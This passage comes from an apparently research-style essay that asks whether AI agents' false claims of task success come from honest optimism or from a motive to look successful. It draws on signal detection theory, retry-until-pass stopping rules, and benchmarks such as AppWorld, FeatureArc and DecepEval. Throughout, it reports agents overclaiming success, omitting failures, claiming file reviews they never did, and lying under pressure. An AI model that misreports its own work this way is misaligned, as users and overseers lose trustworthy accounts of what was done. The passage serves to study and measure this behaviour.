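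| Kumar and colleagues, main agent | 90% of failures | None in 290 successes | Common overclaiming; the instructions discouraged declaring failure |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tau2-bench | 36% to 56% of failures | Not examined | Common overclaiming |
| Smyth and colleagues | 80% of incomplete reviews, including omissions | Not examined | Common overclaiming |
| Yang and colleagues | 69% of admitted errors | No category | Common overclaiming |
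| *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7 points too high | Opus 5: 11 to 15 points too low | Errors in both directions, depending largely on the real score |

Kaddour and colleagues have the strongest case, though their sample is smaller than the number of estimates suggests. Every method was tested on the same 100 tasks, and the three models had only 84 successes in total, counting each model separately. The models also made many of the same mistakes. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction about whether they would succeed on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. The gap between 62% and 11% is probably too large for these limitations to explain, but they make the exact ratio uncertain.

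The AppWorld figures come from agents' actual reports of success and failure, so they are more relevant to the argument. They would be much more convincing if they came from current models and if the grader were known to credit a completed task even when the agent reported failure.

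## What an honest agent's errors would look like

An honest agent should not always aim for zero skew, meaning equal overclaim and underclaim rates. Suppose an agent completes 80% of its tasks and has no idea which ones failed. If it has to report either success or failure, it should report success every time, because it will then be right 80% of the time. Its overclaim rate will be 100% and its underclaim rate zero. It could make the rates equal by tossing a coin to decide each report, but then half its reports would be wrong.

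Most agents have some evidence about how a task went, but an agent that is still unsure should report the more likely outcome. Its errors will then skew towards claiming success on tasks that usually succeed and towards claiming failure on tasks that usually fail, even if it has no motive to prefer either.

### The honest criterion

*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) derives the threshold that maximizes the number of correct answers. The paper is about human observers, but the mathematics also applies to an agent judging its own work.

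Let p be the base rate and x the strength of the evidence, measured from the same midpoint as c. Before the agent looks at the evidence, the odds of success are p/(1 − p). With the normal curves assumed earlier, evidence of strength x changes the odds to:

p/(1 − p) × e^(d′x)

An honest agent reports success when these odds are better than even. Solving for x gives its criterion:

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

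If the agent completes half its tasks, c is zero and the two error rates are equal. If it completes more than half, c is negative and the agent leans towards reporting success. Weaker evidence (a smaller d′) moves c further from zero, because the agent relies more on the base rate.

The agent in the earlier worked example had a d′ of 1.39 and a c of −0.95. Whether its lean was honest depends on how often it succeeds:

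| | Criterion | Overclaim rate | Underclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's actual reports | −0.95 | 60% | 5% |
| Honest reports if 80% of tasks succeed | −1.00 | 62% | 4.5% |
| Honest reports if 35% of tasks succeed | +0.45 | 13% | 40% |

If the agent succeeds at 80% of tasks, the honest criterion explains its whole skew toward overclaiming. That criterion would produce about 160 wrong reports in 1,000 tasks, compared with about 243 if the two error rates were equal. At 35% success, an honest agent would underclaim more often than it overclaimed and make about 223 wrong reports. The actual agent would make about 407, so its skew would need another explanation.

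The most accurate threshold is not always the best one for the user. Maniscalco and colleagues also allow for errors with different costs:

c = [ln((1 − p)/p) + ln Q] / d′

Here Q is the ratio of the harm done by a false claim of success to the harm done by a false claim of failure. If overclaims do four times as much harm, Q is 4. At 80% success, this exactly cancels the effect of the base rate, so the best criterion is zero and the error rates are equal again. An agent that can say "this has about a 70% chance of working" avoids the problem, because users can weigh the harms themselves.

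### Are most claims of success true?

A cruder test of honest reporting is whether at least half of an agent's success reports are true. They should be, on average, if the agent judges the odds accurately and reports success only when it is more likely than not. This test does not require normal curves or an estimate of d′. It also works on pooled data, because if every agent in a group meets this standard, the group as a whole will too.

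The agent that operated a desktop computer in Kumar and colleagues' study passes easily, since 267 of its 331 claims of success (81%) were true. The AppWorld agents fail badly, since only 589 of their 2,014 claims (29%) were true. In the file-review study by Smyth and colleagues, agents falsely claimed complete coverage 409 times and completed only 366 reviews, so at most 47% of their claims of complete coverage can have been true.

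More recent browser agents also fail this test. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered websites to make tasks harder and recorded how often agents ended with an action that marks the task as complete. For each of the nine agents, more than half of the runs that ended this way had failed, and for the worst agent 94% had. Four agents used the action in 99% to 100% of their runs, so some may have treated it as the normal way to stop, which would make it a weaker claim of success than a written report.

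An agent can fail the test because it overestimates its chances of success, which could be an honest mistake, or because it reports success even when it thinks failure is more likely. The test is therefore better at ruling out a well-informed honest agent than at identifying a motive.

### The hard-easy effect

People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, explain it as a consequence of limited information. Someone who has just taken a quiz has an expectation from before the quiz and an impression of how it went. Since the impression is unreliable, a sensible estimate lies between the two:

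estimate = w × prior expectation + (1 − w) × impression

The weight w is between 0 and 1, and it should be larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose a person expected 5 out of 10, w is 0.3, and the impression is correct on average. They will estimate, on average, 2.2 after a quiz on which they scored 1 and 7.8 after one on which they scored 9.

Moore and Healy tested this on 82 people, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes and estimated their scores:

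| Quiz difficulty | Average score | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 |

Participants earned more for accurate estimates of their scores, so they had a reason not to flatter themselves. Those who were least certain tended to overestimate more on hard quizzes and underestimate more on easy ones, as the theory predicts. But part of the error on hard quizzes may come from the scale, since someone who scored zero can only err by guessing too high.

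Language models show the same effect. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the age at which the person would die. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers compared these estimates with probabilities from US life tables. The models' average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true probability was 92.0%.

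Limited information explains why models would underrate their easy guesses, while a wish to look capable does not. Consistent with this, Michael and colleagues found that overconfidence rose much less with difficulty in models that seemed to judge difficulty better. On their scale, where 1 means roughly that a model's confidence does not respond to difficulty at all, the average was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for the others. All of these models are well behind current ones.

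The hard-easy effect explains why errors change direction as tasks get harder, but not the score at which they do. If an agent's prior expectation is honest, this crossover should be somewhere near its usual success rate, and a motive could push it higher. The four coding models that all scored themselves at around 85 had a high crossover, whatever the reason. Even for people, the crossover is only a rough guide. Moore and Healy's participants expected to score 5.36 on average before each quiz, but their estimates switched from too high to too low at a score of about 7. Moore and Healy suggest this was because people had better information about their performance on easy quizzes.

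### What each explanation predicts as tasks get harder

The honest criterion, a mistaken expectation and a motive produce different patterns of error as tasks get harder. The table compares three agents with the same d′ of 1.39. The first is honest and knows its success rate. The second is honest but always expects to complete 79% of its tasks. The third is motivated. It knows its success rate but treats a false report of failure as seven times worse than a false report of success. Each cell gives the overclaim rate, then the underclaim rate.

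| Tasks completed | Honest and well informed | Honest, always expects 79% | Motivated and well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 62% / 4.5% | 60% / 5% | 96% / 0.1% |
| 50% | 24% / 24% | 60% / 5% | 76% / 2% |
| 35% | 13% / 40% | 60% / 5% | 60% / 5% |
| 20% | 4.5% / 62% | 60% / 5% | 38% / 14% |

At 35% success, the mistaken agent and the motivated agent have the same error rates. The formula for the criterion adds the effect of the base rate to the effect of the costs, so an error in one can shift the criterion exactly as much as a change in the other. A study that tests agents at only one level of difficulty therefore cannot use their error rates to tell the two apart.

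As tasks get harder, the mistaken agent's error rates stay the same, while the motivated agent overclaims less. So a falling overclaim rate is compatible with a motive, although it may look like a sign of honesty.

In AppWorld, the overclaim rate fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest, which counts against a completely fixed expectation. The rates are also far too high for honest, well-informed agents. If at least half of the success reports had to be true, there could be at most 589 overclaims to match the 589 successes, or 31% of the failures. The motivated column fits best of the three.

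However, an honest agent could produce the same pattern if it lowered its expectations on harder tasks, but not enough. If agents notice failures more easily on hard tasks, d′ changes with difficulty and the columns no longer apply. Greenblatt's impression that overselling is worst on very hard tasks does not settle the question, because it is not an overclaim rate.

### Other baselines

The honest criterion requires an estimate of how well the agent can judge its work. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the agent's judgement with another judgement of the same task. The choice of comparison determines which explanations they can rule out:

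| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The same model judges work labelled as another's | The model, the work and the evidence | Whose work the model believes it is |
| A human or another model judges the work | The work and the evidence | The judge |
| The agent forecasts its success before starting | The model and the task | Whether there is any work to judge |

If a model rates work more favourably when it believes the work is its own, ownership is affecting its judgement. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. But a label that names another model can itself lower scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges rated work labelled as their own above work labelled as another model's. Compared with their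 scores for unlabelled work, six judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labelled as another model's. A researcher who compared only the two labels would wrongly conclude that GPT-5.5 overrates its own work, when it underrates work it believes is another model's.

Unlabelled work is therefore the better baseline, but comparing against it will not reveal a motive that does not depend on ownership. If training has taught a model to approve of work in general, the model will judge its own work and a stranger's equally generously, and the comparison will show no difference. The small test by Kaddour and colleagues, in which self-preference did not explain the overconfidence, has the same limitation.

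An outside judge can help determine whether the evidence itself was misleading. If careful people read the transcript without the agent's closing message and also conclude that the task succeeded, the agent's mistake was reasonable. Language models are poor substitutes for careful people, since the model judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* did badly even without the closing message.

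The transcripts did contain useful evidence, though. A simple program that learned from the frequencies of words and short phrases scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, where guessing scores 0.5. No language model judge scored above 0.65. In a separate test, the program did almost as well without the closing messages. But it learned from thousands of conversations with known outcomes, and the agents had no such record. It would be unfair to call an agent dishonest for missing a pattern visible only in that much data.

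### Forecasts made before starting

An agent's forecast of its own success is an appealing baseline because the agent has not yet done any work it could oversell. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, then had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake.

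Kaddour and colleagues collected forecasts made before any patch existed, as well as reviews of finished patches. The forecasts exceeded the true success rate by 35 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 37 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 77 for Gemini 3 Pro. The reviews were about as inflated for GPT and Claude, and 22 points less inflated for Gemini. Most of the optimism was present from the start, so a wish to defend finished work cannot explain it. An agent might still want to seem capable when it makes a forecast.

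Seeing a patch could make an estimate less accurate on a particular task. In one case, the forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success and warned that the solution depended on knowing the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewing agent read a plausible patch, thought the logic was sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

Changes in an agent's forecasts as it works are also useful evidence. An honest agent may become more or less confident about an individual task, but its average confidence over many tasks should rise only if it started too low. If the agent starts out too optimistic and correctly interprets what it observes, its average confidence should fall towards its true success rate.

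Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models gained confidence even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to solve.

A high expectation at the start does not explain that increase. Either the models misread the evidence as they worked or something else pushed their estimates up. The researchers told the models that the study was judging the accuracy of their estimates, not their success on the tasks, so the models had no stated reason to exaggerate. They could still have done so out of a habit learned in training. Newer models may behave differently. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell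 sharply during the work.

### When the agent expects the wrong success rate

An agent may apply the honest criterion correctly but use the wrong base rate, perhaps because it formed its expectations on easier tasks. This is an honest error unless the agent learned to expect success through reward.

In one of the browser tasks, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. It submitted the return, received a success message that the researchers had forged, and declared the task finished without checking the status of the order. Such messages are usually genuine, so trusting this one was reasonable, even if a more careful agent would have checked.

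Researchers can create this kind of error through their choice of tasks. Suppose three-quarters of an agent's usual tasks are easy and it completes 95% of them, while the rest are hard and it completes 35%. Its overall success rate is 80%. If it cannot tell the two kinds apart, the honest criterion for every task is −1.00. A researcher who tests it only on hard tasks will see a success rate of 35%, an overclaim rate of 62% and an underclaim rate of 4.5%, a skew that could be mistaken for evidence of motivated error. Moore and Healy recount a similar argument by some psychologists that people look overconfident because experimenters pick unusually tricky questions.

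This defence works only if agents are bad at recognising hard tasks, and some evidence suggests they are. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, found that the models could identify the hardest questions. For the other questions, their judgements of difficulty were barely related to how often they answered correctly.

An honest agent should also learn from failure. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct solution and costing $1 for a wrong one. The models had a 50% chance of succeeding on each contract and learned the result of each one they accepted. At the ninth contract, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%.

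That alone is not unreasonable. Suppose an agent initially expects to succeed on 80% of tasks and gives that expectation as much weight as 20 past tasks, or 16 successes and 4 failures. If it fails four of its first eight contracts, it should expect to succeed on about 71% of similar tasks, because it now has 20 successes in 28. GPT-4.1's predictions are harder to defend, since they hardly changed even though it was told that past failures were a sign of overconfidence. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less confident and much more selective, accepting only about half of offers by the fifth contract.

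The models also acted on their forecasts, generally accepting a contract when their stated chance of success was above a consistent threshold and declining it otherwise. Their decisions were roughly rational given those forecasts, but inflated forecasts led them to accept contracts that lost money. This suggests that the forecasts were not just meant to impress the user, which counts against a motive in the strong sense. A motive in the weak sense is still possible, because models could also act on optimism that came from reward.

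## How errors can favour success without a motive

Reporting errors can also favour success because of how an agent works, how it phrases its messages, or how people find and grade its mistakes. Some of these causes produce a large skew even when the agent judges its own work without bias.

### Stopping once the work passes

Suppose an agent writes a draft, checks it, and submits it if it passes. If the draft fails, the agent writes another, up to five in all. If the fifth also fails, the agent submits it and reports failure. Half of the agent's drafts are good, and the check passes 10% of bad drafts and fails 10% of good ones.

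Each draft has a 50% chance of passing, so the chance that all five fail is 1 in 32. The agent therefore reports success on 31 tasks out of 32. Either report is wrong 10% of the time, which makes 31 overclaims for every underclaim. In 1,000 tasks, the rounded counts are:

| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted draft is good | 872 | 3 |
| Submitted draft is bad | 97 | 28 |

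The overclaim rate is 77.5% and the underclaim rate is 0.36%, although the check favours neither answer.

The skew arises because the agent responds differently to each kind of mistake. When the check wrongly passes a bad draft, the work ends and the user receives an overclaim. When it wrongly fails a good draft, the agent usually replaces the draft, so the user rarely hears about the mistake. Over the 1,000 tasks, the agent checks about 1,940 drafts, wrongly passing 97 and wrongly failing 97. It replaces all but three of the wrongly failed drafts.

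The skew grows quickly with the number of drafts the agent may write:

| Maximum drafts | Tasks completed | Overclaim rate | Underclaim rate | Overclaims per underclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 2 | 70% | 25% | 3.6% | 3 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 1.6% | 7 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 77.5% | 0.36% | 31 |
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 0.01% | 1,023 |

In every row, 90% of the agent's claims of success are true, so it easily passes the test of whether at least half are. But with five drafts, its error rates give a d′ of about 1.93 and a c of about −1.72, well below the honest criterion of −1.01 for an agent that completes 87.5% of its tasks. The formula for the honest criterion is wrong for this agent, because it assumes evidence that varies along a normal curve and the agent sees only a pass or a fail. A researcher who missed this might conclude that a motive explained the difference.

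Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a general formula that covers this case. The share of tasks on which an agent submits a good draft that passed is:

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

Here a is the chance that a draft is both good and passes, s is the chance that a draft passes, and N is the maximum number of drafts. The share of passing drafts that are good is a/s. Raising N brings the result closer to a/s but never above it, so retrying cannot remove the false passes.

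The formula treats all tasks as equally hard. When some are harder than others, retrying makes false passes more common. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this on short programming problems, using a limited set of tests as the check and a much larger set as the ground truth. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts, because models solved the easy problems early and mostly hard ones remained.

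Suppose the agent's drafts are good 90% of the time on half of its tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its drafts are still good half the time overall, but it now makes about 163 overclaims and 2 underclaims in 1,000 tasks. Its claims of success are wrong 10% of the time when made on the first draft and about half the time when made on the fifth.

### How often agents stop on a false pass

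Real agents' checks are much worse than the one in the example. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten coding agents build software features in stages, and used hidden tests to see whether each stage worked. The agent's own last test passed in 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. Of the 367 stages in which the agent's last test failed, 45.2% passed those hidden tests.

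If these agents had simply reported their last test result, they would have overclaimed on about 82% of failed stages and underclaimed on about 14% of successful ones. A habit of working until a test passes is enough to produce this skew.

False passes occur partly because the same agent writes the work and the test. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 completed submissions that had failed an independent evaluation and found that in 71 of them, the program and the calculations used to check it shared an unvalidated assumption or error. An agent described in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) passed 34,212 of its own tests and failed none, then submitted its work with full confidence. The official tests included cases that its own tests had silently accepted.

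Repeating a check does not help much if every check misses the same errors. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) found direct signs that agents stop when they are satisfied. They gave nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, long programming jobs divided into steps, with at least two hours for each step. Only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the time limit. For six of the models, the median failed step used about a quarter to a third of the time available.

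Zeng and colleagues also labelled a sample of final reports from both failed and passed steps. Agents reported completion without naming any shortcoming in 52% of failed steps and 73% of passed ones. The other 27% of passed steps include sessions that ended without a report, so the underclaim rate is at most 27%. Errors still favour success, but much less than in AppWorld.

The rule of working until checks pass does not explain everything these agents did. In another 26% of failed steps, they named failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left.

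Researchers can test whether an agent's stopping rule skews its errors by grading the drafts it discards, or by having it judge one fixed draft with no chance to revise it. If the errors are balanced in these tests but skewed in the final reports, the stopping rule created the skew.

### Whether checking only bad news is a motive

An agent that retries after a failure and stops after a pass treats good and bad news differently, but this can be sensible. In the example, replacing a draft that fails raises the chance of having a good one from 10% to 50%, while replacing a draft that passes lowers it from 90% to 50%. Anyone who wanted working software would follow the same rule, whatever they planned to report.

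Continuing to work after a false pass may also achieve little. In experiments with a simple coding agent, *Done, But Still Working* (2026) found that 25% to 34% of runs that passed a self-test did so with a faulty patch, but only 2% to 6% later reached a working one. This is a good reason to stop but not to report success without a caveat, since an agent could stop at the same point and mention that self-test passes are often false.

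Checking a draft again is different from replacing it. In the example, a second independent check would be as informative about a draft that passed as about one that failed. If a draft passed both checks, the chance that it was good would rise from 90% to nearly 99%. If the second check takes little effort and a false success would be harmful, an honest agent should run it. An agent that rechecks only its failures would then be acting like the psychologists who rechecked only disappointing results.

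Even a sensible stopping rule can produce errors that are motivated in the weak sense if the agent learned the rule because training rewarded work that passed the visible tests.

Some agents in the FeatureArc study did little to check failing results either. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent attributed the failure to something unrelated or to an existing fault. In only 23 of those 321 had it checked by running the same test on the original code. The explanation was plausible, since real projects do contain old failures, but agents accepted it readily. Wang and colleagues did not test whether agents would dismiss a passing result as quickly.

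### Failures the agent cannot see

An agent can only report the failures it notices. Broken work often looks finished, but finished work seldom shows convincing signs of failure, so when an agent accurately describes what it sees, most of its errors will be overclaims of success.

Repairing visible failures makes the imbalance worse. Suppose 100 tasks go wrong, half of them visibly. The agent repairs 40 of the 50 visible failures and reports the other 10 as failures, but it does not detect the 50 silent ones and reports them as successes. Its overclaim rate is 50 of the 60 remaining failures, or 83%. If it repaired all the visible failures, the rate would rise to 100%, even though it would have completed more tasks correctly.

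One person's test of browser agents, which also included the agent that logged itself out, illustrates the difference between silent and visible failures. In the main comparison, two models attempted four tasks 20 times each. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent failed but claimed success:

| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Element count | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
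| Dynamic controls | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete to one | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Across all 160 runs, there were 91 overclaims, and no agent reported failure. Five other runs reached the step limit without a conclusion. In a separate condition, the experimenter broke the session partway through by clearing the browser's cookies and reloading the page. The login page then reappeared in Mistral Small's view, and the model reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs.

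The same model can therefore admit failure when the evidence is obvious. This fits the idea that it had not noticed its other failures. But an agent that wanted to look successful might also admit obvious failures, because the user would be more likely to catch a lie about them.

The experiment is small, and nobody has replicated it. One person wrote the software, ran the tests and checked the results, and found five measurement errors. In one early round, the software accidentally revealed to the agents the fault it was about to introduce, which made that round useless. The broken-session runs also seem to have used the login task, which Mistral Small otherwise always passed, so the comparison varies both the task and how visible the failure was.

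Another result from the same experiment is harder to attribute to a motive. The Llama agent logged itself out and then claimed success in 34 of 89 runs. When the experimenter added three links at the top of the page, moving the Logout link from first to fourth, this happened in none of 26 runs. The agent's incentive to claim success was unchanged, but it no longer clicked the wrong link.

Larger studies also suggest that agents miss many of their own failures. The agents in the FeatureArc study never saw their hidden test results, and they did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34.

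Researchers can rule out silent failures by counting a claim as false only when the agent's own transcript contradicts it. Smyth and colleagues used this standard, so silent failures cannot explain claims to have read files that the agent never opened. Silent failures also cannot explain some of the errors that Zeng and colleagues describe. In one case, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw an invalid number where the documentation called for zero. It accepted the number because the result matched the code from the previous release, and stopped with more than three hours left.

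### Habits of wording

An agent may judge its work accurately but end its messages with a stock phrase such as "task completed successfully". Suppose its judgement is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, and half of its messages use the phrase regardless of the outcome. It will overclaim on 55% of its failures and underclaim on 5% of its successes. If nine in ten messages use the phrase, the rates are 91% and 1%.

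Sometimes the tendency to report success comes from the software around the model. Two of the four AppWorld agent designs never recorded a failure, but models from the same families did report failure in the other two. A researcher who saw only the first two designs might have blamed the models.

A model's training text could have a similar effect. Programmers usually write summaries of their changes when they think the work is finished, so the text may contain many more examples of "this fixes the bug" than of "this was supposed to fix the bug but does not". A model that learned this style by imitation rather than through reward would overclaim without any incentive to look good.

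Changing the format of the report can reveal such a habit. For example, researchers could ask the agent to mark each requirement as met or unmet before it writes a summary. If the agent marks requirements as unmet but leaves those failures out of the summary, poor judgement is not the problem. Asking for summaries in several styles could then help show whether the omission comes from habit or from an attempt to impress, because a stock phrase should disappear when the agent has to word the summary differently.

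### Trusting other agents' reports

An agent that delegates part of a job to a subagent may, in good faith, pass on the subagent's false report of success. A small number of false reports can thus affect many jobs. Suppose a job has ten parts, each with a 10% chance of failing, and the subagents report 60% of their failures as successes but never underclaim. They overclaim on only 6% of the parts, but if the main agent reports success whenever all ten subagents do, it will overclaim on 32% of the jobs.

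Delegation alone does not favour success. If subagents reported 10% of their successes as failures and 10% of their failures as successes, the main agent would receive at least one report of failure in most jobs, including many in which every part had succeeded. In 1,000 jobs it would make about 16 overclaims and 227 underclaims. Errors that favour success must therefore come from the subagents, or from a main agent that sends back only the parts reported as failures, which is another version of the stopping rule.

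An agent can also rely too much on its own earlier work. In the FeatureArc study, 28.7% of passing self-tests were false passes when the previous stage had worked, compared with 75.5% when it had failed. In the latter case, the agent was building on code it wrongly believed to be sound.

Researchers can test whether trust in subagents explains an overclaim by tracing the false statement to the message where it first appeared, or by comparing delegated work with work an agent does alone. When Smyth and colleagues made that comparison, agents working alone, with no subagents to trust, still misled users in about four out of five incomplete reviews.

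### Tests that reject correct work

The ground truth is sometimes wrong. If a test rejects correct work, an honest report of success looks like an overclaim.

The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair problems. OpenAI and expert engineers selected them in 2024, partly to exclude problems with unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

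In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. The description of one mathematical problem covered a single fault, but its tests also checked the repairs of two others. An agent that fixed only the described fault could truthfully report success and still fail the tests.

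The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, even if the 362 problems outside the audit are all sound. Their share of failed tasks, the only tasks used to calculate the overclaim rate, is probably higher, because OpenAI found them among the tasks that o3 often failed.

Suppose an agent misreports 10% of its successes and 10% of its failures, and the tests wrongly reject 10% of correct work:

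| Tasks the agent really completes | True overclaim rate | Apparent overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 33% |
| 95% | 10% | 62% |

The underclaim rate stays at 10% throughout, so the faulty tests cause the entire skew. The effect is larger for the better agent because it has fewer real failures, so the false ones make up a larger share of the total.

This could affect some of the evidence about overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet models working on SWE-bench Verified became more confident even on tasks they went on to fail. Some of the repairs scored as failures may have been correct, in which case the models were right to become more confident.

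Unfair tests could also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI found signs that the models it tested had seen some of the problems during training. In one case, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an option that the hidden tests needed but the description did not explicitly require. A model that remembers such details can pass an unfair test, and may look more honest than an equally honest model that has to rely on the description.

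Tests that accept faulty work have the opposite effect. They make an overclaim look like a true report, and can make an honest admission of failure look like an underclaim. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they could not have detected the false passes in their study if they had used the same limited tests for both checking and final grading.

Asking an AI system to write better tests may not solve the problem. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined 16 AI-written grading programs that contained unjustified requirements. For eight of them, the AI had tested its grader only on solutions that met those requirements, so the tests could not expose the mistake. The paper calls this "confirmatory self-testing".

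People can check whether a test is unfair by comparing it with the instructions. Wang and colleagues did this for 60 stages in which an agent's code passed the agent's own tests but failed the hidden tests. In all 60, the first failed requirement was either in the instructions or implied by them or by the original code, so unfair tests probably explain few of the false passes in that study.

Auditors should review apparent underclaims and accurate reports as well as apparent overclaims. If they look only for mistakes that made the agent seem dishonest, they will correct errors in only one direction.

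### Errors that nobody investigates

Users often discover overclaims but rarely underclaims, because when an agent reports failure, they tend to ask it to try again instead of testing the first attempt. Suppose an agent makes 100 overclaims and 100 underclaims, and users discover 80% of the overclaims but only 10% of the underclaims. They will find 80 overclaims and 10 underclaims, so an agent that errs equally in both directions will appear to favour success by 8 to 1. If nobody investigates reports of failure, all the errors users find will be overclaims.

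This problem affects user complaints and personal accounts such as Greenblatt's much more than benchmarks that test every result.

Users can also discover some overclaims more easily than others. They notice when a program crashes, but they may never learn that an agent skipped half of the files it claimed to have read. Complaints could therefore exaggerate the skew toward overclaims while still missing many of them.

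The best remedy is to check a random sample of tasks, whatever the agent reported. If that is impractical, researchers can plant known errors and see what share of them users find. For example, if users find 40 of 50 planted overclaims and 5 of 50 planted underclaims, the discovery rates are 80% and 10%. Dividing the number of real errors found of each kind by the rate for that kind estimates how many there were, as long as the planted errors are about as easy to notice as the real ones.

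Several of these causes can operate at once, and the effects of some multiply. If users discovered the five-draft agent's errors at those rates, its 31 overclaims per underclaim would appear to be 248.

| Cause | Direction of its effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping once the work passes | Towards overclaims, increasing with the number of attempts | Grade discarded drafts, or ask for a verdict on one fixed draft |
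| Failures the agent cannot see | Towards overclaims | Count only claims that the agent's own transcript contradicts |
| Habits of wording | Towards overclaims if the stock phrase reports success | Ask for the same report in several formats |
| Trusting subagents | Same direction as the subagents' errors if they strongly favour success; towards underclaims if they are balanced | Trace false claims to their source, and test agents working alone |
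| Faulty tests | Towards apparent overclaims if they reject correct work; towards apparent underclaims if they accept faulty work | Review the tests and a sample of every kind of outcome |
| Selective discovery | Towards overclaims, especially obvious ones | Check a random sample of tasks, whatever the agent reported |

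## Tests that separate a motive from honest bias

Honest optimism and motivated error can produce the same overclaim and underclaim rates, so researchers cannot distinguish them by counting errors. A more direct test is to keep the task and the evidence the same, change which answer earns reward or looks good, and check whether the errors change too. Exley and Kessler tested people this way by removing the selfish reason to get a sum wrong. With an agent, researchers can also reverse the incentive, so that reporting failure earns more reward than reporting success.

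Suppose three agents can judge their work equally well, with the d′ of 1.39 from the earlier examples. Each cell gives the overclaim rate, then the underclaim rate:

| What earns reward | Honest noise | Honest optimism | Motivated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting success | 24% / 24% | 60% / 5% | 60% / 5% |
| Reporting accurately | 24% / 24% | 60% / 5% | 24% / 24% |
| Reporting failure | 24% / 24% | 60% / 5% | 5% / 60% |

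Most measurements of real agents resemble the first row, where optimism and motive look identical. An agent could also be partly optimistic and partly motivated, in which case its errors would shift with the reward, but less than in the last column.

Honest agents respond to incentives too. If a user warns that a false claim of success would be disastrous, an honest agent should require stronger evidence before it claims success. A test for motive therefore has to change what earns reward without changing what the user seems to want.

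*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents, shows how difficult it is to separate a motive from honest bias. It compares a neutral condition with an "Induced" one that puts the agent under pressure, and deception was more common under pressure in all three tasks. In one case, a security procedure required independent verification before the agent could mark some credentials as revoked. The added instruction was to proceed and report success, and the agent did so. It might have been obeying what was more or less an order to make the claim.

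In another case, the agent was told that honestly reporting unmodified code would bring an immediate evaluation penalty. This is closer to the test we want because it changes the payoff. Neither noise nor fixed optimism would explain extra false reports under such a threat. But the asymmetry argument is mainly about agents that haven't been threatened, and an agent that lies under pressure may still be making honest mistakes the rest of the time.

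### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, kept the incentive out of the prompt. They worried that a model might disbelieve a strange claim about its grader or recognise it as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated an openly stated conflict between users and a grader as a test and sided with the users.

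The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described what the grader rewards. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so that the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

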